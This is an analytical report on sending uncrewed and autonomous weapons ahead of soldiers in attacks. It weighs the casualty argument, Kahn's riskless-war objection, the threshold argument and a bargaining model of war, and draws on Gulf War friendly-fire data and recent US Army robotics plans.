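# Uncrewed and autonomous weapons in opening attacks: the casualty argument, escalation and human control

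## What sending machines first means

An uncrewed system is a vehicle, aircraft or vessel with nobody aboard. A remote operator or its own software steers it. Armed forces have experimented with such machines for more than a century and increasingly plan to send them ahead of soldiers into the most dangerous parts of an attack, including assaults on defended positions and the strikes that open a war.

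Three positions dominate the debate about these plans. Supporters make the casualty argument that machines should take the most dangerous roles to spare soldiers' lives. Some critics reply with the threshold argument that a government will use force more readily if its soldiers are safer. Others insist on meaningful human control, which requires people to understand, limit and answer for each use of lethal force, and they doubt that this is possible once machines lead an assault.

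### Starting a war and leading an attack

Starting a war is different from going first in an attack, though people on all sides tend to confuse the two. A first strike is the attack that opens a war, or a new front in one. (Nuclear strategists use the term more narrowly, for an attack meant to destroy the enemy's means of retaliation.) The first wave is the part of an attacking force that meets the enemy first, and every attack has one, whoever began the war. Iraq started the fighting over Kuwait when it invaded in August 1990, but the American-led coalition that drove the Iraqis out in February 1991 still had to send somebody through the minefields first. Any defender trying to retake lost ground has the same problem.

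An argument for sending machines in the first wave therefore does not by itself justify attacking anyone. The worry that wars will become easier to start is also not enough by itself to rule out using a robot to lead a counterattack. The difficulty is that a vehicle that can lead a counterattack can also lead an invasion, so an army cannot buy one capability without the other.

How closely the two matters are tied depends on what the machine does. In a ground assault, its job is to reach the enemy's defenses before the infantry. Germany built the Goliath for this in the Second World War. *Unmanned Systems Acquisition and Technology Development* (Gilge, 2010) describes it as a miniature tank about five feet long. An operator drove it by cable toward a bunker or pillbox, where it delivered a 132-pound explosive charge. German factories made more than 7,000 of all variants. Both attackers and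 defenders can need a machine like this.

Opening strikes are a different job, because sending a machine first may also start the war. The U.S. Congress's *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000) contains the clearest early plan for using machines this way. It set the goal of adding uncrewed aircraft to the small stealth fleet that would fly against an enemy's air defenses while they were still fully working.

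In an invasion from the sea, machines can also go up to the shoreline or ashore before the troops. In August 1944 the US Navy sent radio-controlled landing craft full of explosives toward the beaches of southern France to blast gaps in the underwater obstacles before the landing. That invasion opened a new front, so it was a first strike in the wider sense, but its purpose was to free an occupied country.

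### Who decides to fire

*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. By this definition, a robot may be more autonomous in one task than in another. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) reports that the PackBot, a 42-pound bomb-disposal robot that American troops used in Iraq, could retrace its route to its starting point, but a soldier usually drove it by remote control.

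For weapons, the most important task is deciding whether to use lethal force. *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (Hilliker, 2010) cites a Defense Department scale with ten levels of automation and one by Singer with seven, but three levels are enough for the debate about first waves.

- **Remote control.** A person steers the machine and fires its weapon. The crew of a Predator drone, sitting at a ground station, decides when to release a missile.
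- **Supervised autonomy.** The machine does the work while a person watches and can step in. The Phalanx gun on warships can search for, track and shoot at incoming threats by itself, with a crew standing by to stop it.
- **Autonomous weapons.** Once activated, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Before launching the Israeli Harpy drone, a person chooses an area and a type of target. The drone then flies there, listens for air-defense radars and dives into one with a 32-kilogram warhead.

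These boundaries are less firm than they look in the list. A Phalanx in automatic mode also selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it is an autonomous weapon too, although someone can still switch it off. Operators can move some machines from one category to another by changing a setting. Hilliker describes the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung built for the border zone between the two Koreas, as having one mode in which a human must consent to lethal force and another in which the gun fires on its own.

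Most of the machines now called robots in combat, including most of those in Ukraine, are mainly remote-controlled. Remote control was even more common in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gilge wrote in 2010 that soldiers steered all of the main American ground robots there by radio, and Arkin and Sukhatme reported in 2015 that technicians still usually drove bomb-disposal robots themselves. Software has since taken over more of the driving and flying, but a reader who sees the word "robot" in an account of a battle still learns little about whether a person or a machine decided to fire.

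### Friction

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, used the word friction for whatever separates real war from war on paper. In *On War*, which his widow published in 1832, he compares the commander to a traveler who expects to cover two more stages of a journey before nightfall, an easy few hours on a good road. But the next station has no fresh horses, then the country turns hilly and the road bad, and by dark the traveler is glad to find any bed. Each mishap is ordinary, but they add up. An army suffers more of them than a traveler because any of its many people, tired and in danger, can cause a delay or make a mistake.

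Some of these mishaps kill people. This report uses "friction casualties" to mean a force's own dead and injured from accidents, confusion, friendly fire and chance encounters. The term is not an established category. Military records list these losses under several headings, and nobody publishes a total.

The best figures are for friendly fire. In the 1991 Gulf War, it killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24 percent, and accounted for 72 of the 467 wounded, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions. The Pentagon had at first counted 11 friendly-fire deaths. It raised the number in August 1991 after investigators found chemical traces of American munitions on the wreckage, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans*.

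The 24 percent figure would not apply to every war. Iraqi fire killed few Americans, which pushed the share up, and the depleted uranium in American tank shells left evidence that earlier weapons did not. But the 2 percent that military writers had long assumed for earlier wars was almost certainly too low. The Office of Technology Assessment found at least 10 percent wherever good data existed and thought 15 to 20 percent might be normal. All these figures exclude accidents away from the fighting, so friction casualties as a whole must have been higher.

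One incident from the same study shows how such deaths happen. Two American units were driving side by side through the desert at night, with a low rise between them. They passed on either side of some Iraqi infantry, who fired rocket-propelled grenades at one of the units. Tank crews in the other unit mistook the explosions for the muzzle flashes of Iraqi tanks and shot back, hitting American infantry vehicles. The tank crews did not know where the other unit was, and better gunsights alone would probably not have prevented the mistake. In a RAND study of mock battles at a US Army training center, knowing where neighboring units were would have prevented half of the 18 friendly-fire cases.

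Friction matters especially in the first wave because the early stages of combat have historically been among the most likely times for friendly fire. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, the office that studies the US Army's own operations, reached this conclusion in 1992 and listed poor visibility and the boundaries between units as the other main danger points.

Sending machines first should reduce an attacker's own casualties, up to a point. Of the 35 Americans killed by friendly fire in the Gulf War, 28 were in vehicles. Had those vehicles been empty, the same mistakes would have destroyed only equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005) put the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft at 100 times that of crewed aircraft, but those accidents killed no pilots because none were aboard.

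But soldiers still follow behind the machines, in the same darkness and with the same neighbors, and the machines can fail in their own ways. Hilliker extends Clausewitz's idea of friction to small coding errors, stray signals from mobile phones, and jamming by either side. He cites a South African anti-aircraft gun that ran out of control during a 2007 exercise, which he attributes to a software fault. The gun killed nine people and kept firing until its magazine was empty. Sending machines first would change who is exposed to friction and probably save lives, but there is no reason to expect it to end the confusion.

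### From land torpedoes to the 2001 targets

Gilge traces the wish to spare soldiers the first contact with the enemy back to 1915, when an inventor designed a remotely guided tracked vehicle to carry up to 1,000 pounds of explosives across no man's land. It never had any real effect, and an American "land torpedo" of 1918 was never used. The Goliath reached the battlefield in large numbers, but Gilge judges that the technology of the time severely limited all these early machines.

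Uncrewed aircraft did better, mainly as scouts. The Fire Fly, an American reconnaissance drone, flew 3,435 missions in Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War, though Singer notes that 16 percent of the drones crashed. The US Army's next large project, the Aquila, was to provide 780 small drones for $560 million. The Army kept adding requirements, and by 1987 it had spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes before the program ended. Clearing mines is plainly a job for the first wave of an attack, and in 1991 the Army owned a handful of tanks converted to do it without crews, but it left them behind when its main force drove into Iraq.

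Congress tried to speed the adoption of uncrewed weapons by setting targets in an act that became law on October 30, 2000, though it is often dated 2001 after its fiscal year. One-third of the aircraft in the deep-strike force were to be uncrewed by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Singer says the main motive was a belief that, after the victory of 1991, in which few Americans died, the American public would no longer tolerate many casualties.

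The U.S. Congress wrote that reaching the targets "shall be a goal", which is weaker than the mandate that later writers, including Singer and Hilliker, describe. It also defined both fleets narrowly. The deep-strike force meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 new uncrewed aircraft able to get through working air defenses. Ground combat vehicles meant only those the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, its modernization program at the time, and so excluded the existing tank fleet.

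Even so, the armed forces missed both targets. When Congress set them, the Pentagon had no uncrewed deep-strike aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Air Force and Navy merged their efforts to build one into a joint program, J-UCAS. Congress itself cut the Air Force's funding for it by almost half in fiscal 2005, and the Pentagon ended it in 2006, according to *Defense Acquisitions*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A Navy project for a carrier-based aircraft was to replace it. *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, a set of slides by a Pentagon official (Weatherington, 2006), gives a new aim of making about 45 percent of the future long-range strike force uncrewed. No uncrewed deep-strike aircraft had entered service by the end of 2010.

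The government canceled Future Combat Systems in 2009, along with its planned ground vehicles, one-third of which were to be uncrewed. As the 2015 deadline for the one-third target approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, conceded that the Army would fall well short. Defense Daily reported in *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* that she thought the target had proved too expensive and too technically difficult.

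### Robots in Iraq

Ground robots spread anyway, for a reason lawmakers had not foreseen. American forces had none on the ground when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Singer counts 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Hilliker's figure of "more than 6,000" bought and sent to Iraq and Afghanistan together is much lower and hard to reconcile with Singer's, but both indicate very fast growth.

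Roadside bombs led American forces to use robots in Iraq. At the peak of the insurgency in 2006, there were nearly 2,000 bomb attacks a month, and they caused 40 percent of American troop deaths in Iraq. A robot with a camera and a gripper could drive up to a suspicious object and take it apart while the technician stayed at a distance. These robots saved lives, but disposing of bombs is very different from assaulting a defended position.

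There were also armed versions, such as SWORDS, a tracked robot on which soldiers could mount a machine gun or a grenade launcher. Singer lists street patrols, sniping and checkpoint security among its uses, but it seems to have done less fighting than this suggests. According to Gilge, the armed robots had gone to Iraq and Afghanistan but by 2010 had not fired a shot at an enemy. Commanders distrusted the new technology, and "involuntary movements" during testing added to their distrust. The Marine Corps general in charge of urgent equipment requests said that no unit in the field had asked for one. That reluctance has since weakened considerably. The US Army now plans for machines to make first contact with the enemy, and both sides in Ukraine have used armed ground robots in attacks.

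## The case for robots in the first wave

The casualty argument is that a commander should not send soldiers to lead an assault when a machine could do it. The people who meet the enemy first are in the most danger, so sending soldiers would risk their lives needlessly. For the same reason, a police department that owns a bomb-disposal robot should not send an officer to defuse a bomb by hand.

### Strawser's principle

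Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2010 article, *Moral Predators*. He wrote about remotely controlled armed drones, but built on a general rule he called the principle of unnecessary risk (quoted in full in Olsthoorn 2022, *Killing from a Safe Distance*). Under this rule, anyone who orders someone else to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that is just, does not make the world worse, and does not expose the subordinate to potentially lethal risk. Such a risk is allowed only if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

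Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, sets out the path from this principle to a duty in four steps:

1. If a goal is morally justified, we must minimize the risk to our soldiers in pursuing it, as long as we can do so without sacrificing some greater value.
2. Using a drone in place of conventional forces usually reduces the risk to our soldiers.
3. Using a drone in place of conventional forces usually does not sacrifice any greater value.
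4. So using drones in place of conventional forces is sometimes obligatory.

The argument concludes that commanders sometimes have a duty to use drones, so a commander who sends a pilot instead is sometimes doing wrong. The premises do not establish how often the duty applies. Suppose drones are safer for soldiers in 60 percent of justified missions and sacrifice nothing important in 60 percent. Both conditions must then hold in at least 20 percent of those missions, but possibly in no more.

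The principle applies only to good goals, so the cause has to be just. The machine also has to do the job as well as the soldier would. If a robot can reach a trench but cannot search it or hold it afterward, the principle allows sending infantry. Strawser adds that protecting soldiers must not interfere with their ability to act justly, so a commander could not use the principle to defend a robot that saves soldiers by killing bystanders.

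Jenkins thinks the claim about greater values is the controversial one and the claim about soldiers' safety is close to obvious. The safety claim does seem close to obvious for aircraft, because nobody can shoot down a drone's crew, although crews can suffer post-traumatic stress, as Olsthoorn points out. It is much less obvious for a ground assault, where soldiers follow a short way behind the robots and a failed robot attack may warn the defenders. Supporters of robots in the first wave therefore have to show that the robots make soldiers safer, which supporters of drones could mostly take for granted.

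Strawser's principle is also not an argument for autonomous weapons, because a remote-controlled machine already takes the soldier out of danger. Strawser opposes drones that choose targets on their own. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he says in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*.

### From a "robotic vanguard" to a new command

American generals wanted to replace soldiers with machines long before Strawser wrote. In 1969 William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam, said he was confident the American people would applaud developments that replaced "wherever possible the man with the machine". He was thinking mainly of sensors, data links and automated fire control.

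In a 2016 speech, Bob Sadowski, chief roboticist at the Army's tank research center in Michigan, said robots should meet the enemy first. He called for a "robotic vanguard" because whatever makes first contact is at the greatest risk, and he wanted the robot to be "the bullet catcher who takes those rounds" (Vergun, 2016, *Robots*).

The Army was a long way from this at the time. Its robotics work was still mostly about supply convoys, and it was testing its driverless vehicles on roads. Sadowski also saw that an army that replaces 16 drivers with 16 driverless vehicles loses the 16 rifles the drivers carried to protect the convoy. To make up for this, he considered arming the vehicles, with a soldier pulling the trigger from a distance.

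By 2023 the idea of sending robots first had become a slogan. That August, General James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, said "Shame on us if we make first contact" with a human again, and proposed sacrificing robots instead. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) quotes a version from October: "We should never again trade blood for first contact." According to *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025), the short form, "no blood for first contact", is one of the Army leadership's two main messages about robotics, along with the message that machines will not replace humans.

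Young and Winstead describe the experimental platoon that the Army set up at Fort Moore, Georgia, to test this. It had 18 soldiers, with four in its headquarters, five running the aircraft and nine running the ground robots. In an attack, the platoon's drones go farthest forward. One type looks for targets, and others drop bombs on what it finds or dive into it. Behind them come three small vehicles called Origins, usually carrying machine guns, and two dog-shaped robots that scout buildings. The rest of the infantry follows. A soldier operates each Origin's gun by remote control, and all 18 soldiers are still on the battlefield, but farther back.

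In exercises, the drones had "tremendous success", destroying whole platoons and armored vehicles before any soldier fired. The ground robots drew fire away from the troops but had more trouble. Their radio range was short unless a drone relayed the signal, they needed careful power management and more rugged construction, and the platoon's many radios could jam one another. Soldiers in the lead rifle platoon also often opened fire too early, before the robots could make first contact.

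These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but they come from mock battles, and Young and Winstead were sharing the experimental unit's experience, not auditing it. They do not compare casualties with and without the robots.

In March 2025 the Army planned to field its first "human-machine integrated formation" platoons by 2027, with one version for armored units and another for infantry, according to The Washington Times (2025). Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Judy, an officer on the program, said the aim was to have machines make first contact and to push the line of robots as far ahead of the troops as possible. Given how the 2001 targets turned out, it would be unwise to treat 2027 as more than a goal.

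The Army was still experimenting with autonomous warfare in the fall of 2026. In *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (Federal News Network, 2026), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, compared the task with that of a Coco, a small sidewalk delivery robot. If a Coco can get from one place to another, he said, "surely your Army can figure this out". But a Coco does not come under fire, and it travels on sidewalks, while the problem Sadowski had named ten years earlier was off-road driving. The Army has also created the job of robotics technician. These soldiers will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems in operations, according to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026).

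On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, reported that the command was due to be established late in 2027.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo dated November 30, the Pentagon plans to confer with Congress about the command's powers by December 31, nominate a commander by January 7 and begin operations by October 1, 2027. So in early December 2026 the command is a planning team with an approved mission. A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, although the memo notes that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't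 pass a law in time.

The approved mission is about building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, delivering "persistent combat power" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. It does not mention soldiers' lives, although the casualty argument may have helped win support for the command. A military that buys robots mainly because they are cheap and plentiful will not necessarily use them in the way that exposes the fewest soldiers to danger.

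### What a robot can do at the front

Supporters also claim that robots can do some things in a first wave better than soldiers can.

One reason to send robots first is to find the enemy. Defenders who shoot at a robot reveal their position, and Sadowski expected robots to pinpoint the direction of incoming fire. If the defenders hold their fire, the robot keeps advancing. Young and Winstead call this a significant dilemma for the enemy. The dilemma is weaker if the defenders can destroy the robot with a mine, or with a small drone whose operator is hiding kilometers away, because doing so reveals very little about where they are.

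Robots can also clear obstacles. Attackers who have to get through a minefield or a ditch usually open a narrow lane and send everyone down it, so the defenders know where to aim. Opening the lane is perhaps the most natural job for a machine, because the work is predictable and extremely dangerous. Soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tested uncrewed systems for this job in August 2026, according to *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026).

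Losing a robot costs money, but a factory can build another. A commander can therefore reasonably send a robot on a mission it probably won't return from, which no decent commander would do with a soldier if there were an alternative. But production has to keep up with losses, which can be enormous. Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

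Ferguson also doubts that robots will let armies manage with fewer people. He argues that a major war between technological equals would escalate until only large numbers of soldiers could settle it, and he warns against using machines to justify shrinking the force. His argument counts against some of the bolder forecasts he collects, such as a British analyst's 2017 prediction that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. It does little to weaken the casualty argument, because an army can put robots in front without cutting any soldiers, as the Fort Moore platoon did.

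The most ambitious claim is that robots could fight more lawfully than people. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may have only a second to decide whether to shoot, and hesitating could be fatal. Under that pressure, soldiers sometimes kill people who posed no threat. A robot has no life to protect, so its makers can design it to hold fire until somebody shoots at it.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a similar argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* and other papers. He thinks that autonomous machines could become capable of "performing more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers" (quoted by Ferguson). They would feel no fear or anger, and they could risk waiting when they were unsure of a target. Arkin is predicting what engineers could build, and the Fort Moore trials did not test his prediction because people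 controlled the guns.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan raises two difficulties in his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012), written for a book that Strawser edited. A person who controls a weapon remotely still judges the target, and may misread the situation or act irrationally. If software makes the decision, the enemy can exploit its rules. For example, if a weapon fires only at people with certain markers, such as uniforms, enemy soldiers could take the markers off. Doing that against human troops is risky, because the troops may give up trying to tell soldiers from civilians and shoot everyone. A robot would stop firing, so its owners would have to loosen its rules, and it would lose the restraint that made it attractive.

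McMahan is right that remote control doesn't remove human error. But it keeps part of the advantage Arkin describes, because an operator in a safe place can also wait. Olsthoorn suggests that drone pilots far from the battlefield may be less subject to frustration, peer pressure and the wish for revenge. If so, much of the benefit comes from keeping people out of danger, and an army could get it without letting software decide whom to kill.

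A rule that robots may fire only after being fired on is harder to exploit than a rule about uniforms, because an enemy who never shoots does not stop the attack. But it gives the enemy the first shot every time. A commander will accept that only if robots are cheap and losing one does not endanger the soldiers behind it.

### When sending robots first saves lives

How reliable the robots have to be depends on what happens when they fail. This example illustrates that with invented numbers.

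Suppose thirty soldiers have to take a trench. If they attack alone, each has a 20 percent chance of being a casualty, so their commander should expect 6 casualties. The commander could send robots first. If the robots clear a lane through the mines and draw the defenders' fire, the risk to each soldier falls to 5 percent and the expected number of casualties to 1.5. If the robots fail, the soldiers still have to take the trench, but the defenders are now awake and know where the attack is coming from. The risk to each soldier then rises to 26 percent and the expected number of casualties to 7.8.

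Let *p* be the chance that the robots succeed. The expected number of casualties with robots first is

1.5*p* + 7.8(1 − *p*) = 7.8 − 6.3*p*

This is less than 6 when *p* is greater than 1.8 ÷ 6.3, or about 29 percent.

| Chance that the robots succeed | Expected casualties, robots first | Difference from soldiers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5 | 0.5 more |
| 29% | 6.0 | none |
| 50% | 4.7 | 1.3 fewer |
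| 80% | 2.8 | 3.2 fewer |

The required success rate is low because a success prevents 4.5 casualties while a failure adds only 1.8, so robots that fail more often than they work can still be worth sending. This is probably the best reply to the objection that robots break down too often to use in the first wave.

The result is sensitive to how many casualties a failed robot attack causes, though. If it caused 12 instead of 7.8, the robots would have to succeed 57 percent of the time to break even. If it caused no more than an attack without robots, any chance of success would be enough. The break-even rate also depends on how much success reduces casualties, and would be 47 percent if success reduced them only to 4.

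The example also assumes that the soldiers attack regardless of what happens to the robots. A commander who can call off the assault after watching the robots fail might lose no soldiers, which may be one of the best reasons to send robots first, but the enemy then keeps the trench. Under Strawser's principle, robots replace soldiers only if they achieve the goal as well as soldiers would, so a fair comparison must count trenches taken as well as casualties.

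No army has published reliable values for all these numbers. They will also change during a war as defenders learn. A robot that draws fire from everyone in a trench the first time may draw none a month later. The fighting in Ukraine offers the best chance so far to check these numbers against real assaults.

### Kahn's objection

Some philosophers would object to the casualty argument even if the robots worked perfectly. Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that killing in combat loses its traditional moral justification when war carries no risk.

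Kahn starts from a puzzle, which McMahan reconstructs, about why anyone may kill soldiers if they are morally innocent. Soldiers do not choose which wars they fight in, and Kahn thinks this makes them innocent even when their government is in the wrong. His answer is that soldiers on each side threaten those on the other, so each may kill in self-defense, whatever their governments are fighting for. Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) reproduces a passage in which he writes that it is "the willingness to die that creates the license to kill".

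If one side faces no danger, its members cannot be defending themselves, so they lose the license to kill. Kahn concludes that riskless war has to become a kind of policing, with different rules of engagement. That would be a large change, because soldiers may shoot an enemy conscript who is asleep or eating breakfast, while police officers generally may not shoot a suspect who threatens nobody at that moment.

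As Jenkins presents it, Strawser replies by asking why it should be wrong to achieve a justified goal more safely. Armies have used cannon, artillery and cruise missiles to kill from beyond the enemy's reach, and few people think those weapons are wrong in themselves. Drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". The military mostly agrees, and Olsthoorn quotes US Admiral Gary Roughead, who never wanted to see a sailor or marine "in a fair fight".

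The comparison with artillery does not fully answer Kahn, who could say that gunners face some risk and drone crews face none. Strawser's deeper objection is that permission to kill depends on the justice of the cause. Only soldiers on the just side have it, and they have it even if they face no danger.

McMahan shares that view and adds an objection that seems to me more damaging, that Kahn's account would forbid too much. Troops who intervene in another country to stop a massacre are under no threat before they arrive, so they could not claim self-defense when they attacked the killers, whatever weapons they carried. The killers could even prevent the troops from ever gaining that right by ignoring them. Kahn allows intervention where two sides are already using force against each other, but this leaves out genocide against people who cannot fight back. A theory with that result is probably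 wrong about why killing in war is ever permissible.

Galliott (2012), in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, argues that the moral equality of soldiers is harder to overturn than Strawser supposes, and that if a conflict becomes uneven enough, the justification for going to war may disappear and leave only some form of policing. Hall, in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, goes further and compares drone attacks to execution, because a drone, unlike the person facing it, has no life to lose. But Hall says this criticism would no longer apply if both sides had drones, which is now common.

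Kahn's objection is much weaker against robots in a first wave than against the drone campaigns he and Hall have in mind. In the invented assault, soldiers follow the robots into the trench and take 1.5 casualties even when everything goes well. The risk is smaller than before, but both sides still face it. An opening strike by uncrewed aircraft, with nobody following, comes closer to killing without risk.

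Even there, I think Kahn's point about rules is the part of his argument worth keeping. Soldiers are given wide latitude to shoot quickly because waiting could get them killed. An operator in no danger lacks that excuse and should have to meet a stricter standard before firing. Arkin hoped machines would make such restraint possible, so he and Kahn are closer on this point than they seem.

### Whether the war should be fought

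Strawser's principle applies to orders to accomplish a good goal, so it assumes that the cause is just and can't be used to decide whether to go to war. If the cause is unjust, the way to spare soldiers is to keep them at home, because giving them robots only makes it safer for them to fight an unjust war.

McMahan agrees with Strawser that removing risk is good for soldiers who fight in a just war, but points out that nobody can restrict the weapons to such soldiers. The same machines might make governments more willing to stop a genocide and aggressors less afraid to attack, so the safety of those who intervene has to be weighed against the safety of aggressors. Jenkins replies that the threshold argument must be judged case by case and is no objection to drones in themselves. That is enough to defend Strawser's claim about a particular justified mission, but it does not help a government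 decide whether the world would be better if every army had the machines.

The 29 percent figure would be the same in a just or an unjust war, and it covers only a single attack. With robots that succeed half the time, each assault results in 4.65 casualties on average instead of 6, and a commander might reasonably order more assaults. Six assaults with robots would result in about 28 casualties, more than the 24 from four assaults without them.

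## The case that robots make wars easier to start

According to the threshold argument, a government is more tempted to attack if it has robots, just as a commander might order six assaults with robots but only four without them. The argument holds even if the robots never break down or shoot the wrong people, and it gets stronger as they get better at keeping their own side's soldiers alive.

The argument assumes that fear of casualties restrains governments. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* applies this to the United States, where the public reacts badly to battlefield deaths unless national survival seems to be at stake. American legal limits on war also depend on the presence of troops. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must notify Congress within 48 hours of deploying military forces and withdraw them after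 60 days unless Congress allows them to stay. A president who sent only machines might argue that no forces had been deployed and that these deadlines did not apply. That is still mostly hypothetical, because current drones need ground crews fairly close to the fighting.

### Equal and unequal opponents

Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a group of AI researchers, argued in 2024 that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes attacks politically easier to launch because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. Machines can already take over many battlefield roles, so the danger does not depend on future superintelligence. It would also remain if the weapons killed fewer civilians. More accurate weapons might even make attacks easier to launch, since civilian deaths are another reason for voters to object to a war.

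Proponents of this view expect governments that attack a much weaker opponent to face less protest at home over wars of aggression. Between equals, they expect more low-intensity fighting that could escalate into a broader war. For example, two rival navies might patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. Sinking one of these boats kills nobody, so a commander may risk it, and the other navy may sink one in return. After a few such exchanges, one side might hit a ship with a crew, and a war could begin that neither government had decided to start.

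Remote-controlled weapons also keep their owners' soldiers out of danger, so the threshold argument applies to them too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains why autonomy could make the effect larger. Remote-controlled weapons need human operators and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Autonomous weapons could avoid both limits, letting a government attack on a much larger scale without sending more people.

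Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose requiring a human presence on the battlefield, so that no government can attack without putting some of its own people at risk. This is different from requiring human control. An opening strike by uncrewed aircraft would not meet the requirement, even if pilots controlled the aircraft from thousands of kilometers away. Infantry walking behind an autonomous gun vehicle would meet it, even if they controlled nothing. The US Army's experimental platoon at Fort Moore probably would too, because all 18 of its soldiers are on the battlefield.

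This proposal conflicts with Strawser's principle, which allows lethal risk to soldiers only when it helps to achieve the goal. It would endanger some soldiers partly so that the prospect of their deaths makes politicians hesitate. Its supporters could reply that it would save many other soldiers by keeping them out of unnecessary wars. But that depends on governments obeying the rule, and a government planning a war of aggression has the least reason to obey. The rule would also have to specify how close the soldiers must be, since a few technicians well behind the robots might be nearly as safe as they would be at home.

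### The bargaining model of war

Reducing what a country expects to lose in a war may not make war more likely, because the other side can often prevent it by giving way. The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, starts from the standard theory of why wars happen, which James Fearon set out in 1995. Fighting is wasteful and nearly every war ends in a settlement, so the two sides would do better to agree on that settlement beforehand. The theory has to explain why they sometimes don't.

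Suppose countries A and B both want a province worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. The war causes losses of *cA* for A and *cB* for B, measured as fractions of the province's value.

- On average, A gets *p* − *cA* from fighting, so A prefers any peaceful share larger than that.
- B wins with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets 1 − *p* − *cB* on average. B prefers peace as long as A's share is smaller than *p* + *cB*.

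Both countries therefore prefer to war any split that gives A between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB*. This range is *cA* + *cB* wide, the amount the war would waste.

If *p* is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.2, A will accept any share above 0.4, and B will let A have any share up to 0.8. If they have split the province equally, neither has a reason to fight. Suppose A then acquires robots that cut its cost to 0.05 without changing its chance of winning. A's minimum rises to 0.55, so its 0.5 share is now worse for A than war.

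War can still be avoided, because B would rather let A have as much as 0.8 of the province than fight, which leaves plenty of room for a new deal. In the model, A will demand more and threaten to attack, and B should give way. If A had already held 0.6 of the province, lower expected losses from war would have given it no new reason to fight. The worrying disputes are those in which a country has put up with an arrangement mainly because too many people would die in overturning it.

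So the threshold argument is primarily a prediction about demands and crises. Some of those crises would end with B surrendering territory under threat. Nobody would die, but this would still be a harm, and judging the effect of robots by counting wars would miss it.

### How a demand turns into a war

The crisis becomes a war only if something else goes wrong. Fearon considered three possibilities: the two sides cannot divide what they are disputing, they lack information about each other, or they cannot commit to a deal. He discounted the first because one side can usually pay the other to give up what is in dispute.

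Bargaining can fail if B does not believe A. Any country making a demand has a reason to exaggerate, so B can't simply trust A's claim that robots have lowered its cost of war. Suppose B knows that A's cost is either 0.05 or still 0.2, but not which. B can concede the extra 0.05 and keep 0.45 of the province for certain. If it stands firm, it keeps 0.5 if A is bluffing, but gets only 0.2 on average if A attacks. Standing firm is the better choice if B thinks the chance that A is serious is below one in six, so B can reason correctly and still end up in a war.

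Gartzke thinks robots make such doubts harder to remove. A country that sends machines instead of soldiers shows much less willingness to take losses, and its enemy may conclude that it doesn't care enough to risk anything else. The machines may also be hard to assess. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a possible war between people and advanced AI, and lists the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities as one source of failed bargains. Rival armies would have a similar problem, because satellites can photograph parked vehicles but can't test their software.

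A government can also be wrong about its own prospects. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI could appear to offer a path to quick victory, and cites Germany's plan in 1914 to defeat France rapidly and then turn on Russia. The war lasted four years, killed 10 million people and ended in Germany's defeat. A government decides whether to fight based on the casualties it expects, which may be far fewer than its soldiers suffer. Robots that only seemed to reduce casualties could therefore make governments more willing to go to war without saving any lives.

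Commitment fails when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose A has better robots today but expects B to catch up within a year, which would reduce A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. B can promise not to exploit its new strength, but no court can enforce the promise. After the shift, B would rather fight than let A have a share above 0.5, which is A's 0.3 chance of winning plus B's 0.2 cost of war. At the old cost of war, fighting now is worth 0.4 to A, so A might well wait. With robots, fighting now is worth 0.55, more than the best share A can expect later. Ignoring whatever A could gain in the meantime, it should attack.

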